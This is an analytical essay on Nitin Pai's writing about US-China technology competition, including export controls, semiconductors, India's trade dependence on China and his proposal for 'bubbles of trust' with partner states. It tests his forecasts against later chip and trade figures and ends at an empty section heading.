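# Nitin Pai on the US-China technology rivalry and where India should stand

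## Nitin Pai and the rivalry he writes about

Nitin Pai is an Indian writer on public policy and international relations. He co-founded and directs the Takshashila Institution, a think tank and school of public policy in Bengaluru. Since 2020 he has written regularly about the contest between the United States and China over advanced technology, mostly in the Indian business daily *Mint*. He believes Washington is pursuing containment, an effort to hold back China's overall power that goes well beyond denying it particular weapons. He expects the technology industry to divide into an American and a Chinese system, separated by a porous line he calls the bamboo curtain. He argues that India should keep out of the Chinese system and work with the United States and its friends to build "bubbles of trust", his phrase for close economic and technology ties among partner states.

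### The columnist and his columns

Pai studied electrical engineering at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and later earned a master's degree in public administration at the National University of Singapore. He worked as a technology policymaker in the Singapore government for more than a decade, according to his official biography, the Takshashila Institution's *Nitin Pai*. The Mercatus Center's *Nitin Pai on Educating Citizens* credits him with helping to deregulate telecommunications and roll out broadband there. He moved back to India in 2012, according to his Business Standard author profile, *Nitin Pai*.

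The Takshashila Institution, which Pai runs, describes itself as non-partisan and non-profit in *Welcome to Takshashila*. Its code of conduct, on its *Takshashila Ombudsman* page, opens with the values it advocates, including economic freedom and "realism in international affairs". These two values partly predict Pai's positions. A realist expects great powers to deny each other advantages, and a believer in economic freedom will be wary of national self-sufficiency as a response.

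Pai's column, The Intersection, appears every other Monday. A typical instalment, on semiconductors (Mint, 2024), is about 800 words long and covers the motives of American policy, the state of Chinese chipmaking, the likely shape of the industry in a decade and the lesson for India. Pai quotes Chinese and American officials, but he gives no source or calculation for his estimate of how many years the controls have set China back. A column like this is much better evidence of what Pai thought on a given date than of whether he was right.

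Pai also posts columns on his blog, *The Acorn*. Some are unedited drafts, and the wording can differ from what the newspaper printed. In November 2023, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco, he titled one column "The United States will continue to try to contain China's technological progress", while Mint titled it *Containing China's technology ecosystem will remain a US policy priority*. The rivalry is only one of his subjects. Of the 23 posts he listed between September 2023 and April 2024, two deal directly with American efforts to hold back Chinese technology. Others concern the price of water, a ban on firecrackers and the politics of Papua New Guinea.

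Takshashila's other researchers publish longer work under their own names. Pai's deputy, Pranay Kotasthane, chairs the Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme*, which has a team of fourteen that includes Pai. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami (2026), another member of the team, uses historical cases from the nuclear, space, defence and computing sectors to explain why attempts to deny technology to other states work or fail. The paper gives readers enough detail to dispute the choice of cases or the lessons Goswami draws from them, which an 800-word column seldom does. These researchers' conclusions are their own and not necessarily Pai's.

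### How an export control works, and why chips suit it

Most of the American measures at the centre of Pai's columns are export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers them. Bhandari (2023) describes the main parts of the system in *The Geopolitics of the Semiconductor Industry and India's Place in It*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India.

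A seller first checks whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technologies. An item's place on the list helps determine whether shipping it to a given country requires a licence. The seller then checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that may receive American exports only under licence. Sales to them can require a licence even for items that are not on the Commerce Control List. If a licence is required, the seller applies to the bureau, which approves or refuses. Being on the Entity List is therefore not always a complete ban. According to the reports Bhandari cites, the bureau often granted licences for sales to listed Chinese firms.

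The rules also apply to goods that never enter the United States. Under the 2019 measures, a foreign-made product escaped control if American content made up less than 25 per cent of it, and sales to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, continued under this exemption. The Commerce Department then turned to the foreign direct product rule, which also takes into account the tools used to make a product. For example, if a plant in Taiwan used American machines to make a chip to Huawei's design, from May 2020 it needed Washington's permission to deliver that chip, even though the chip had no American parts and neither the seller nor the buyer was American. A plant that ignored the requirement risked losing access to machines it could not work without.

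Such a rule works only when the buyer has no other supplier. If one country stops selling steel, others will fill the order. Advanced chips are different because of how the industry grew. Semiconductor companies once designed and manufactured their own chips. As factories became more expensive, many kept designing chips but outsourced the manufacturing to specialists, a business model that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) pioneered. Packaging and testing went to countries such as Malaysia. Bhandari calls this "fragmentation by default" because companies were trying to lower costs and the United States had no national strategy for keeping its lead in manufacturing.

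That left very few firms at the hardest steps. In 2020 only TSMC and South Korea's Samsung were manufacturing at the 5-nanometre process node. (A process node is the label for a generation of chip manufacturing, and a smaller number means a more advanced one.) Only ASML, a Dutch company, built the machines that print the finest circuits. American firms led in design software and in several kinds of factory equipment, and Japanese firms led in others. The machines also need spare parts and regular servicing, so a supplier can withhold help long after the sale. This explains why Washington has pressed other governments as well as its own companies. Pai names Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as places it has pushed to restrict equipment, parts, raw materials and service contracts.

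The method has limits. Huawei saw the restrictions coming and ordered months' or even years' worth of chips, according to Bhandari. American firms also lose revenue when they lose Chinese customers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) broadly favours the controls but warns that relying on them too heavily could reduce American leverage over time and strain relations with allies.

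### American measures from 2018 to 2024

The first Trump administration opened trade talks with China over the US trade deficit and what it saw as unfair practices. Chips were not yet central to the dispute. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm that had lied about its compliance with an earlier sanctions settlement. The administration later lifted the ban, which Bhandari regards as largely a bargaining chip. That June China offered to buy more American semiconductors, and US officials even asked technology executives which products they could free from controls.

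As late as February 2019, the Trump administration thought China should buy more American chips, because cutting it off would encourage it to build its own industry. American chipmakers helped defeat the idea. Trade statistics count a chip as an export to the country where a company packages it, so the promised sales would have counted as exports to China only if the firms had moved packaging plants there. They did not want the expense or the added dependence on Beijing.

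In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The rule on foreign factories followed a year later, and in August 2020 the department widened it to cover chips that Huawei had not designed. The Biden administration kept these measures and added to them. In August 2022 Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States.

The rules of October 2022 went much further than earlier measures, which had singled out companies. They applied to China as a whole and covered the most advanced chips, the machines for making them and, in the words of the Indian news site ThePrint, "the US talent to use them", since American citizens now needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines during 2023. That October, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules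 to cover chips that the American company Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under the limits. In December 2024 it restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need and added about 140 more names to the Entity List.

In his 2024 column, Pai dates the American squeeze from the summer of 2022. That date fits the campaign against the Chinese chip industry as a whole, but it leaves out the previous four years, when American policy moved from negotiating over trade to cutting off a single company.

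People who have studied the policy closely disagree about whether it amounts to containment. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a Carnegie Endowment study (2026). They describe an administration that made technology the centre of its China strategy but aimed at "competitive coexistence", because it believed neither country could defeat the other without unbearable losses. They concede that some interviewees may have been flattering themselves. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's authors, who support the controls, call them an effort to contain China's technological advancement.

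### India in 2020

India and China appeared to be on friendly terms at the start of 2020. The two governments had announced 70 joint activities to mark 70 years of diplomatic relations, according to *India Should Constrain, Not Contain, China*, an essay on the website of the Indian politician Shashi Tharoor. China was India's second-largest trading partner, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi had opened ports, power generation and telecoms technology to Chinese investment.

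In June Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley in Ladakh, along the two countries' de facto border. Twenty Indian soldiers and an uncertain number of Chinese soldiers died. Banerjee writes in *Strike Back!* that it was the first bloodshed along the border in four and a half decades. Two weeks later the Indian government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, saying they were sending users' data to servers abroad without authorization. Kotasthane, a guest on the Brookings podcast *India's technology competition with China* (2023), pointed out that the government released no data or white paper to support the charge.

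In April, two months before the Galwan clash, India began requiring investors from neighbouring countries to seek government approval, a rule that in practice mainly affects China. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, the other guest on the podcast, recalled that even earlier, during the Doklam standoff of 2017, the defence ministry had told soldiers on the border to delete certain Chinese apps. Kotasthane said the government never formally banned Huawei and ZTE, though it came to exclude them from trials of 5G mobile networks.

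Components were much harder to give up than apps. By Ray's figures, India imported about $5.38 billion of chips in 2021, the year after the clash, and $4.25 billion of that, nearly four fifths, came from China. Firms elsewhere probably designed some of those chips, since trade figures do not show who designed a chip, but India still depended on shipments from China.

India depended on American companies for software. Most of its smartphones ran on Google's Android and most of its office computers on Microsoft's Windows, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold cloud computing to Indian businesses. Even the app ban relied partly on Google and Apple, which removed the apps from their Indian stores. This dependence caused less alarm than dependence on China because, Kotasthane said, China is a strategic adversary of India and the United States is not. He still favoured working with Chinese companies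 on technology that is not critical, including many kinds of chip. Ray was more doubtful, since Beijing has shown that it can turn all sorts of ties into weapons.

All of this bore on strategic autonomy, India's aim of making its own decisions without binding itself to any one power. The idea descends from non-alignment, the policy of staying out of both Cold War camps that guided India for decades after independence in 1947. Smith (2020) observes in *Strategic Autonomy and U.S.-Indian Relations* that non-alignment was looser than its name suggests, as India drew closer to both superpowers in the 1960s and 1970s when the threat from China grew. Frédéric Grare, in a chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), argued that the new rivalry did not fundamentally change Indian policy, and that India would cooperate more closely with Washington and continue to manage Beijing carefully.

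Three months after Galwan, the historian Srinath Raghavan stated the condition for this more exactly, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2020) that India has room for manoeuvre as long as it gets on better with the United States and with China than they do with each other. Washington and Beijing were by then on very bad terms, but after twenty of its soldiers died at Galwan, India could hardly be sure that its own relations with Beijing were any better.

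The Quad, which brings together Australia, India, Japan and the United States, offered India a way to move closer to Washington. The four governments had revived it in 2017 after a lapse of about a decade. It still has a place in Indian policy. Hindustan Times' *Navigating an era of tech disruption* (2026) lists it, along with Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure AI supply chains, among the partnerships in which technology is increasingly important. The Quad's members consult on security and technology, but no Quad treaty obliges them to defend one another, which made it easier for India to join while keeping its strategic autonomy.

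## 2020 and 2021: the case for ties with the United States and its partners

Pai made his case for closer ties with Washington in two *Mint* columns. *The US-China tech war is being fought across a bamboo curtain* explains what the Americans were doing and why, and *India should create bubbles of trust with its geopolitical allies* discusses how India should respond. The copies on the Takshashila Institution's website are undated, but the second column sits among posts about the American presidential election of November 2020, and in it Pai says the first appeared "a few months ago". That suggests the first was published in the middle of 2020, around the time of the border clash and the app ban.

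In 2021 he reworked the proposal for the Quad in an essay, *A Middle Path to Economic Cooperation*. He wrote it for the Sydney Dialogue, a technology conference run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, and The Hindu published a shorter version.

### The bamboo curtain and its five fronts

Pai counts five fronts in the technology war: semiconductors, network infrastructure, operating systems, platforms and content. Chips go into networks and devices, operating systems run the devices, and platforms such as TikTok run on top of those and carry the content. Beijing moved first, decades earlier, with the Great Firewall, the filtering system that censors the internet in China. Pai regards the firewall as defensive, but he wrote that by 2020 Washington was on the offensive on all five fronts.

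American policy in August 2020 fits his description. Since April the State Department had been pressing European phone companies not to buy 5G equipment from Huawei and ZTE, so that traffic to and from American embassies would avoid Chinese hardware. On 5 August Secretary of State Mike Pompeo set out to exclude Chinese providers of every kind, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Trump and Pompeo stop the internet we want to get off* (2020). The next day President Trump signed an order banning TikTok.

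Trump's officials said they were protecting national security against spying and influence operations by the Chinese government and companies acting for it. Pai thinks the deeper reason was that states watch their relative power, and China's had come too close to that of the United States. Three decades of globalisation had moved high-tech factories out of the United States. American firms and investors profited, but the move also strengthened a country that both parties in Washington had come to see as an adversary. In his view, the United States wants to widen its lead again by holding China back and rebuilding its own industry.

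If Washington cared only about security, China might ease American pressure by opening its equipment to inspection or storing American users' data in the United States. But if Washington cares about relative power, such concessions will achieve little and the pressure will probably outlast any one president.

The breadth of the measures is some evidence for Pai's reading. The Internet Governance Project pointed out that Pompeo's August programme covered far more than government communications. TikTok is a less clear case, because Trump's order that its Chinese owner sell the American business would address fears of spying but would also hand a successful company to an American buyer. That October, a commentator writing for the Carnegie Endowment noted the irony that American companies had long complained of being forced to hand over technology in China.

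During the Cold War, "bamboo curtain" meant the border of communist Asia, the eastern counterpart of the Iron Curtain. Pai's version is porous, so India could choose a side and still trade with China.

### Bubbles of trust, step by step

Pai wanted India to stay out of the Sinosphere, his word for the countries and firms that depend on Chinese technology and rules. He also wanted it to form bubbles of trust with the United States, Japan, Taiwan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Indian companies, professionals and consumers would then be in what he called "circles of opportunity".

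Pai took the method from air travel during the pandemic. After governments grounded most international flights in 2020, some pairs of countries formed "bubbles" that let passengers fly between them. He proposed that India do the same in technology, first settling terms with one strategic partner at a time and then exploring whether the bubbles could merge into larger ones. He thought political changes might revive interest in global agreements on trade, technology and climate, but he wanted India to put these closer relationships first.

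Starting in pairs is easier because two governments have fewer interests to reconcile than seven. It also suits a list that includes Taiwan, which India does not formally recognise. Merging the bubbles would be harder. If India agreed one set of data rules with Japan and another with the United States, at least one agreement would need renegotiating before the two bubbles could join. In January 2026 Sharma, Kadiyala and colleagues, a Takshashila team that included Pai, suggested a way to merge them in *India Must Architect Sectoral Plurilateral Blocs to Overcome Geopolitical Coercion*. The first members would get a small arrangement working, settle its rules, and then admit only newcomers who accept them.

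Pai called the six partners India's "geopolitical allies" and added in brackets, "there, I said the word". Indian officials had long avoided calling other countries allies. Sullivan de Estrada's *India and Security Norms in the Liberal International Order* recounts that India, like many former colonies, resisted joining American-led security arrangements and stressed sovereignty and non-aggression instead. By 2020 the government was less cautious. Foreign minister S. Jaishankar said that year that non-alignment had been "for a specific era" and that India needed to take risks, as quoted in the Observer Research Foundation's *Challenges and opportunities for India in the post pandemic geopolitical landscape*.

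Pai's own reason for speaking of allies was China. In July 2020 he told Forbes India that Chinese aggression was producing a "countervailing coalition", according to a Takshashila post, *Nitin Pai quoted in Forbes India about the Chinese App ban*. He used the word "allies" loosely, since his bubbles would not commit any member to defend another.

### The 2021 version for the Quad

In the Sydney Dialogue essay, Pai presents bubbles of trust as a middle path between the extremes of laissez-faire globalisation and technological sovereignty, a country's attempt to make all its critical technology itself. He thinks laissez-faire globalisation gave China the power it now uses against liberal democracies. The pandemic and a popular backlash against China had pushed the Quad governments towards self-reliance, but Pai calls technological sovereignty self-defeating because no country can match what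 the rest of the world invents.

Pai argued that the four Quad countries share values and interests, which creates trust, and that their strengths complement one another. The United States leads in intellectual property, Japan in high-value manufacturing, Australia in niches such as quantum computing and cyber security, and India in human capital. The Quad had announced a working group on critical and emerging technologies in March 2021, and Pai wanted the group to draft a framework for the next summit. The framework would cover only the information industries, which he defined by the same five fronts as in 2020. He hoped this narrow scope would spare the four governments the long negotiations that trade agreements usually need.

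Under Pai's proposal, private investors and entrepreneurs would do most of the work, while governments would help pay for technology infrastructure and take a common position on technical standards. On semiconductors, he preferred joint research, preferential access to design tools and stronger intellectual property protection to subsidies for self-sufficiency. On cyber security, he wanted the Quad to pursue "the containment of the Sinosphere in cyberspace" and to counter "the hacking of minds", by which he appears to mean propaganda and influence operations. He had used the word containment in 2020 to describe American policy, and was now recommending a form of it to India and its partners. The containment phrase does not appear in The Hindu.

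The proposal also no longer included Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea because they are not Quad members, though Pai expected bubbles to attract new partners over time. The four Quad governments would adopt the framework together, whereas previously India would have begun with one partner at a time. Pai names people as India's main strength but does not ask the other three countries to make it easier for Indians to work there.

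### Did globalisation favour China?

Pai says the Chinese market was never as open to foreign companies as foreign markets were to Chinese ones. He says China has always kept out foreign media, technology and software companies.

He is right about consumer internet services. The Berggruen Institute's *Weekend Roundup* describes how China kept out Google and Facebook, which left its huge market to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. But over the same decades China welcomed foreign investment in manufacturing and joined global supply chains. "Always walled out" is too strong for technology as a whole, since Pai himself wrote in his 2024 Mint column that China used to buy half of the world's chip production.

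In October 2026 finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman said India had spent a decade asking for better access to the Chinese market, and blamed "non-tariff barriers" for keeping out generic drugs, bovine meat and farm produce. China's foreign ministry replied that it never aims for a trade surplus. Business Standard's *India's trade deficit with China likely to hit $150 billion in FY27* (2026) reports both statements, and says that Indian exports to China rose 38 per cent from April to October 2026, with assembled circuit boards the largest item. But those exports came to only $14 billion, about a seventh of what India bought from China.

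A trade deficit does not prove unfair trade, since Indian factories may want Chinese parts more than Chinese buyers want Indian goods. Pai has nonetheless hardened his view, writing in *Creative conservatism can make our foreign policy more effective*, a December 2025 *Mint* column, that China "does not really believe in two-way trade".

### Do Chinese companies answer to the Party?

Pai says that Xi Jinping formally requires Chinese firms to follow the Communist Party's political agenda, and that even before this requirement, nobody could tell where private ownership ended and the party-state began.

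A few months after the bamboo curtain column, on 24 October 2020, Alibaba's founder Jack Ma publicly criticised how China regulated financial technology firms, as the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* (2020) describes. Within days the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. If Beijing could do that to one of the country's most famous businessmen, few Chinese companies could refuse an order from it. But Ma had spoken against official policy, so he plainly had interests of his own. The episode supports the claim that the Party can compel private firms, but it counts against the idea that they are indistinguishable from the state.

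The Chinese government's power to compel companies may be reason enough for an Indian official to avoid a Chinese supplier of telecoms equipment, because the harm would come in a crisis. It is a weaker reason to avoid a Chinese company that makes chargers or toys.

### Courts, citizens and data

Pai is less sure of the trust between partners than his slogan suggests. He says shared values and interests already create it, but he also asks the Quad's working group to strengthen trust in one another's courts and citizens. Members would therefore still have to build some of the trust that the bubble depends on. A company is unlikely to move valuable designs to a partner country if it doubts that the courts there would protect them.

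He also concedes that liberal democracies have no consensus on how to govern technology, including privacy, data governance, competition between platforms and the digital economy. He asks only that the Quad keep its differences from widening. India already restricted the movement of data abroad in telecoms and finance and was considering more rules to keep data inside the country, according to ThePrint. Such rules would heavily burden India's cloud providers from the United States, a partner country.

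In his Forbes India comments on the bans on Chinese apps, Pai said China had long blocked foreign apps and was "hardly in any position to complain" when others did the same. That is a fair point about reciprocity, but it fits awkwardly with his claim that authoritarian and democratic countries differ fundamentally in how they treat information. If India and the United States ban apps because China does, that difference becomes smaller.

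### India's imports from China

Pai himself notes that each Quad country imports more from China than from the other three combined, which is the most awkward fact for his proposal.

In the financial year 2021-22, which ended in March, India bought more goods from China than from the United States, Japan and Australia together. Reserve Bank of India figures put imports from those three countries at about 5.55 trillion rupees, or roughly $75 billion. In *Trade deficit in India* (2022), DGCI&S, the government's trade statistics office, put China's share of Indian imports at 15.5 per cent for the first ten months of that year. India's total import bill for the year was a little over $610 billion, so China's share was worth about $95 billion.

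By 2025-26, India's imports from China had reached $131.6 billion, compared with $52.9 billion from the United States, according to PTI's *China surpasses US as India's largest trading partner in FY26* (2026). The trade deficit with China was a record $112 billion. Imports from all seven G7 members, including the United States and Japan, totalled $125 billion that year (New Kerala, 2026), less than those from China alone. The G7's share of Indian imports had fallen from 18 to 16 per cent in five years.

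The gap is still growing. Between April and October 2026, India imported $97 billion of goods from China, 31 per cent more than a year earlier. The top five items were telecom equipment parts, memory chips, other integrated circuits, personal computers and lithium-ion products. All but the last belong to the information industries that Pai wanted the Quad countries to organise among themselves.

Pai answers that replacing China is "neither practical nor desirable". He wants the Quad countries to manage their dependence on China while they build something new among themselves. This removes the contradiction, but he never says how much dependence would count as managed, so nobody can tell from import totals whether India has succeeded.

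Part of the increase also comes from India's success in exporting electronics. Its factories now export far more of them, especially smartphones, and rely on Chinese components to make them. Chinese officials defend the trade by arguing that their parts and machinery support Indian manufacturing. In The Wire's *India's imports from China reach $80 bn in first half of 2026*, the Indian diplomat Vikram Doraiswami comes close to accepting this argument. He would like imports that Indian firms can add value to, and finds finished consumer goods harder to justify. Business Standard's *India must turn China trade dependence into domestic value addition* (2026) also calls for more manufacturing at home, along with better access to the Chinese market.

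A more useful test of managed dependence is whether India could buy a critical part elsewhere if China stopped selling it. By that standard, importing memory chips from China matters far more than importing toys, unless Indian firms have a supplier in South Korea or the United States ready to replace the Chinese one.

### What India gains inside the circle

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2024) concluded that India's measures against Chinese technology had not seriously harmed India and had barely affected trade. They helped a few Indian companies, and American companies even more. India may well be better off aligned with the United States and its partners, but the United States seems to have gained more from these early steps.

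Asialink's *India's resilience depends on diversified trade* favours trading across rival camps. It ranks countries by how widely they spread their trade among politically close and distant partners. India is in the top quarter for exports and near the middle for imports, and Asialink considers that spread enormously valuable as the world economy fragments. Pai could reply that his bubbles cover only the information industries, so India could keep selling other goods to anyone. The two positions conflict only if a partner requires India to give up Chinese suppliers as a condition of joining.

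The idea of choosing trusted partners remains popular. In December 2026, Hindustan Times recommended that India work with trusted nations at the frontier of technology and become a dependable supplier in the fields where it is strong.

Pai has since co-written a brief with a different choice of partners. In it, Sharma and colleagues propose twelve small groups of countries, each focused on one field and based on a bubble of trust. None includes the United States or China. The AI group would consist of India, France, the United Arab Emirates and Japan. Another group would build digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems, as an alternative to the platforms of American companies and the Chinese government. A third would manage migration to Japan, South Korea and Australia, which gives India's human capital the place it lacked in 2021. Of the six partners Pai named in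 2020, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea each belong to at least one group, while the United States and Taiwan belong to none. Sharma and colleagues still want India to continue its "westward tilt" for capital, markets and technology, and to deal with China where it needs infrastructure investment or access to the Chinese market.

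## 2022 to 2024: American chip controls and India's opening

In 2020 Pai described five fronts in the technology war. After the American chip controls of October 2022, he concentrated on one front, semiconductors. In two *Mint* columns, from November 2023 and March 2024, he explained why he expected the controls to last. Both columns contain forecasts that can be checked against later evidence.

### The Biden-Xi meeting of November 2023

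Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco after six months of preparation by cabinet-level officials. In four hours of talks, Xi agreed to crack down on fentanyl exports and reopen military communication channels, and they found some common ground on the risks of AI. They issued no joint statement. In *The Xi-Biden meeting in San Francisco did not achieve much* (Mint, 2023), Pai concluded that Xi had backed down, because he dropped his usual coldness even though the Americans conceded nothing.

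Other observers attributed this to China's weak economy, the embarrassing dismissal of Xi's own appointees, and the growing strength of the Quad and Aukus, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Pai added the chip controls to these causes. He quoted a New York Times journalist's account that Xi protested longest and loudest about losing access to the fastest chips.

Pai expected containment to continue because it was working. Chipmakers race to reach the market first, so a company that starts late tends to fall further behind with each generation. Pai thought this could set China back by as much as a decade relative to its rivals. He also thought Beijing had few ways to retaliate "beyond restricting some rare earth exports", so Washington had no reason to give up the policy. As further evidence that the controls would continue, he cited a bipartisan congressional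 commission, which had just asked for a yearly assessment of how well they worked and how far allies were cooperating.

Pai was right that the controls would continue, as the new restrictions of December 2024 showed. But he underestimated China's power to retaliate, and mentioned rare earths only as an exception. MP-IDSA's *US–China Tech Rivalry*, a brief from a defence think tank in New Delhi, counts at least 16 minerals and related products whose export China has restricted since 2023, including gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In April 2025 Beijing added seven rare earths in reply to American tariffs, and rare earths became one of its main means of retaliation.

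In the column, Pai blamed Xi for most of the break between China and the American technology industry. He wrote that executives on Wall Street and in Silicon Valley wanted the China boom back, but that Xi had "created a context where politics trumps economics". *Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire* (2025), by some of Pai's colleagues at the Takshashila Institution, similarly argues that Xi's tighter state control and aggressive posturing changed how the world responded to China.

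This is hard to reconcile with Pai's 2020 explanation that states watch their relative power and China's had come too close to America's. On that account, any Chinese leader who made the country strong enough would have met American resistance. The two explanations are compatible if China's power gave Washington the motive and Xi's conduct left American companies unable to talk it out of acting. But Xi's conduct alone does not explain the timing, because he had led China since 2012 and Washington was still open to selling China more chips in 2018.

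### Chips as a form of power

Pai gave his fullest account of the controls in *Taking a step back* (2024), published in Mint on 11 March. He argues that governments have become obsessed with semiconductors because power in the information age comes from data, algorithms and intellectual property, which are abstract. Governments can get hold of only hardware and people, and chips are the hardware that everything else depends on. In his view, chips now play the part that land, sea routes, factories and nuclear weapons played before.

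He adds that chips are "zero-sum goods in a massively non-zero sum economy". Only one company can install a particular chip, whereas any number can use the same algorithm at once. The description fits best when factories cannot keep up with demand. Within a few years, companies can build more factories, so one country's purchases need not come at another's expense. But Pai thinks governments are after relative power, which is zero-sum however many chips the factories make.

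Pai does not quite endorse the obsession with chips. He writes that power comes from them "at least in the eyes of world leaders and top policymakers". The newspaper headline, which the Takshashila Institution's *Commentary* page reproduces, is qualified in the same way: "Geopolitical power is now seen to flow from the pins of microchips".

When the Biden administration introduced the controls, its national security adviser said they rested on "straightforward national security concerns", citing hypersonic missiles, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. Pai accepts that chips have a military use but calls it narrow. He argues that the most advanced chips let the United States dominate the world economy, and that Washington is therefore containing a competitor as well as limiting a military rival by withholding them.

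Even a government concerned only with weapons would have to block many civilian sales, because a processor that trains a shopping assistant can also train a targeting system, and American officials have little means of checking how a Chinese buyer uses it. The scope of the controls therefore does not show the motive behind them. Pai's claim about their effect is stronger, since they hold back China's commercial technology whatever their purpose.

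### What the controls cost everyone else

Pai had reservations about the chip war. Besides the lost Chinese sales, it leaves two industries that duplicate each other's work, each with a smaller network of users and developers. It also spreads political risk to technology that nobody owns. His example is RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. Anyone may use it to design a chip without paying for a licence. He called Washington's moves against RISC-V unwise.

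RISC-V is hard to restrict because its specification is already public. The United States could stop its engineers from contributing, but Chinese engineers would keep using the standard. China already hosts one of the world's three leading RISC-V conferences, according to MP-IDSA. American restrictions could easily give Chinese companies more influence over the standard, and would make RISC-V a riskier choice for designers in countries such as India.

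Finally, Pai worried that turmoil in the chip industry could slow the move to clean energy. He wrote that the resulting climate damage might exceed all the other harms, but gave no estimate. The direct effect is probably small, because solar inverters and electric cars mostly use older chips, which the American controls largely leave alone. Chinese retaliation could more plausibly cause the harm he feared, because Beijing's restrictions also cover minerals used in electric car batteries.

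### Chinese chipmaking in 2026

Pai forecast that in 2024 Chinese industry would "at best be capable of 14nm chips", while the United States would be at 2nm, about four generations ahead. He knew that Huawei had already shown 7nm processors but discounted them because their maker had used Western equipment bought before the sanctions.

Both numbers were off. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, began shipping 7nm chips in about 2022, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a study by Ahmad and Wagner (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The best chips on sale in early 2024 were 3nm chips that TSMC made in Taiwan, often to American designs. TSMC did not begin volume production at 2nm until late 2025. The gap in 2024 was therefore nearer two generations than four, and Pai himself had written "a couple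 of generations" four months earlier.

If he meant that China could not get past 14nm without foreign machines, the forecast is harder to refute, because SMIC still uses them. It cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Notebookcheck reports that it relies on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment. DUV light is too coarse to print the smallest features in one pass, so SMIC prints a single layer in several, each slightly offset from the last. The extra passes take time and make errors more likely.

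SMIC has taken this method further than Pai allowed for. It makes the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's latest phones on N+3, its third-generation 7nm process. Ahmad and Wagner took one apart and found that its transistors are packed about as densely as on TSMC's N6, a process from 2020. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reported that SMIC's process is 38 per cent less dense overall than Intel's newest, 18A. The closest wires on SMIC's chip are 32.5 nanometres apart, against 36 on Intel's process. That comparison made headlines but makes SMIC look more advanced than it is, because wire spacing is only one influence on density.

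TechInsights, another firm that dismantles chips, found in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that N+3 is significantly less scaled than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, judged that N+3 also lacks the performance and power efficiency of modern processes. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, likewise called the efficiency gap significant.

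TSMC and Samsung were already making 5nm chips in 2020, so SMIC is roughly six years behind on density. Only the part of that lag caused by the controls counts towards Pai's forecast that they had set China back "at least five but potentially more than ten years", and SMIC was already several years behind TSMC before they began. The controls account for five years of the lag only if SMIC would have almost caught up with TSMC by now without them. A setback of more than ten years is not possible on these figures, though it could still happen if SMIC gets stuck at the limits of its older machines while its rivals move on.

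Pai also expected the effort to cost Beijing hundreds of billions of dollars over a few years. The $47.5 billion third phase of China's main state chip fund makes that estimate plausible but does not prove it.

### Chinese AI models

Pai saw a possible way for China to get round the controls. He wrote that a chip's capabilities depend on how people use it as well as how fast it is, and that better computing methods and algorithms "can offer alternative paths to development".

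Progress in AI models supports Pai's remark about methods better than progress in chips does. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones, a far smaller gap than in chipmaking. Pai's estimate of a lost decade would have been badly wrong if read as a forecast for Chinese AI, and his remark about methods helps explain why.

Some Chinese models may owe their quality to better hardware than Washington meant their developers to have, as well as to clever methods. Until October 2023 Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's redesigned chips. According to MP-IDSA, American officials have since worried that more powerful chips reach China through Malaysia and Thailand.

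Huawei is also trying to make up for weaker processors by improving the connections between them, so that large numbers can work as one. In *China's chip push gains momentum*, Ma (2026) reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027 and promised yearly upgrades until 2029. These are a company's plans, which state media have an incentive to praise. If Chinese chips remain less efficient, a cluster of them will need more electricity to do the same work.

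### Two industries with some shared suppliers

Pai predicted that over the next decade the chip industry would divide into two systems that "intersect at some levels but sharply diverge at the cutting edge". The leading manufacturers would have to stay apart, while many suppliers lower down could work with both sides if their governments let them. The prediction applies the 2020 idea of a porous bamboo curtain to a single industry.

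SMIC's accounts fit the prediction so far. In the third quarter of 2026 the company had record revenue of $3.19 billion, of which 90.8 per cent came from China and 7.8 per cent from the United States, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Washington put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, but the list does not stop Americans from buying its chips, and American customers spent about $250 million with the company that quarter.

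The overlap is small, though, since customers outside China and the United States accounted for only 1.4 per cent of SMIC's revenue. Chinese demand was also growing faster than demand elsewhere, and SMIC shifted capacity to meet it. American officials warned in 2019 that a cut-off would spur Chinese chipmakers. That warning now looks sound, since SMIC's profit more than doubled in a year.

### India's chip subsidies and plants

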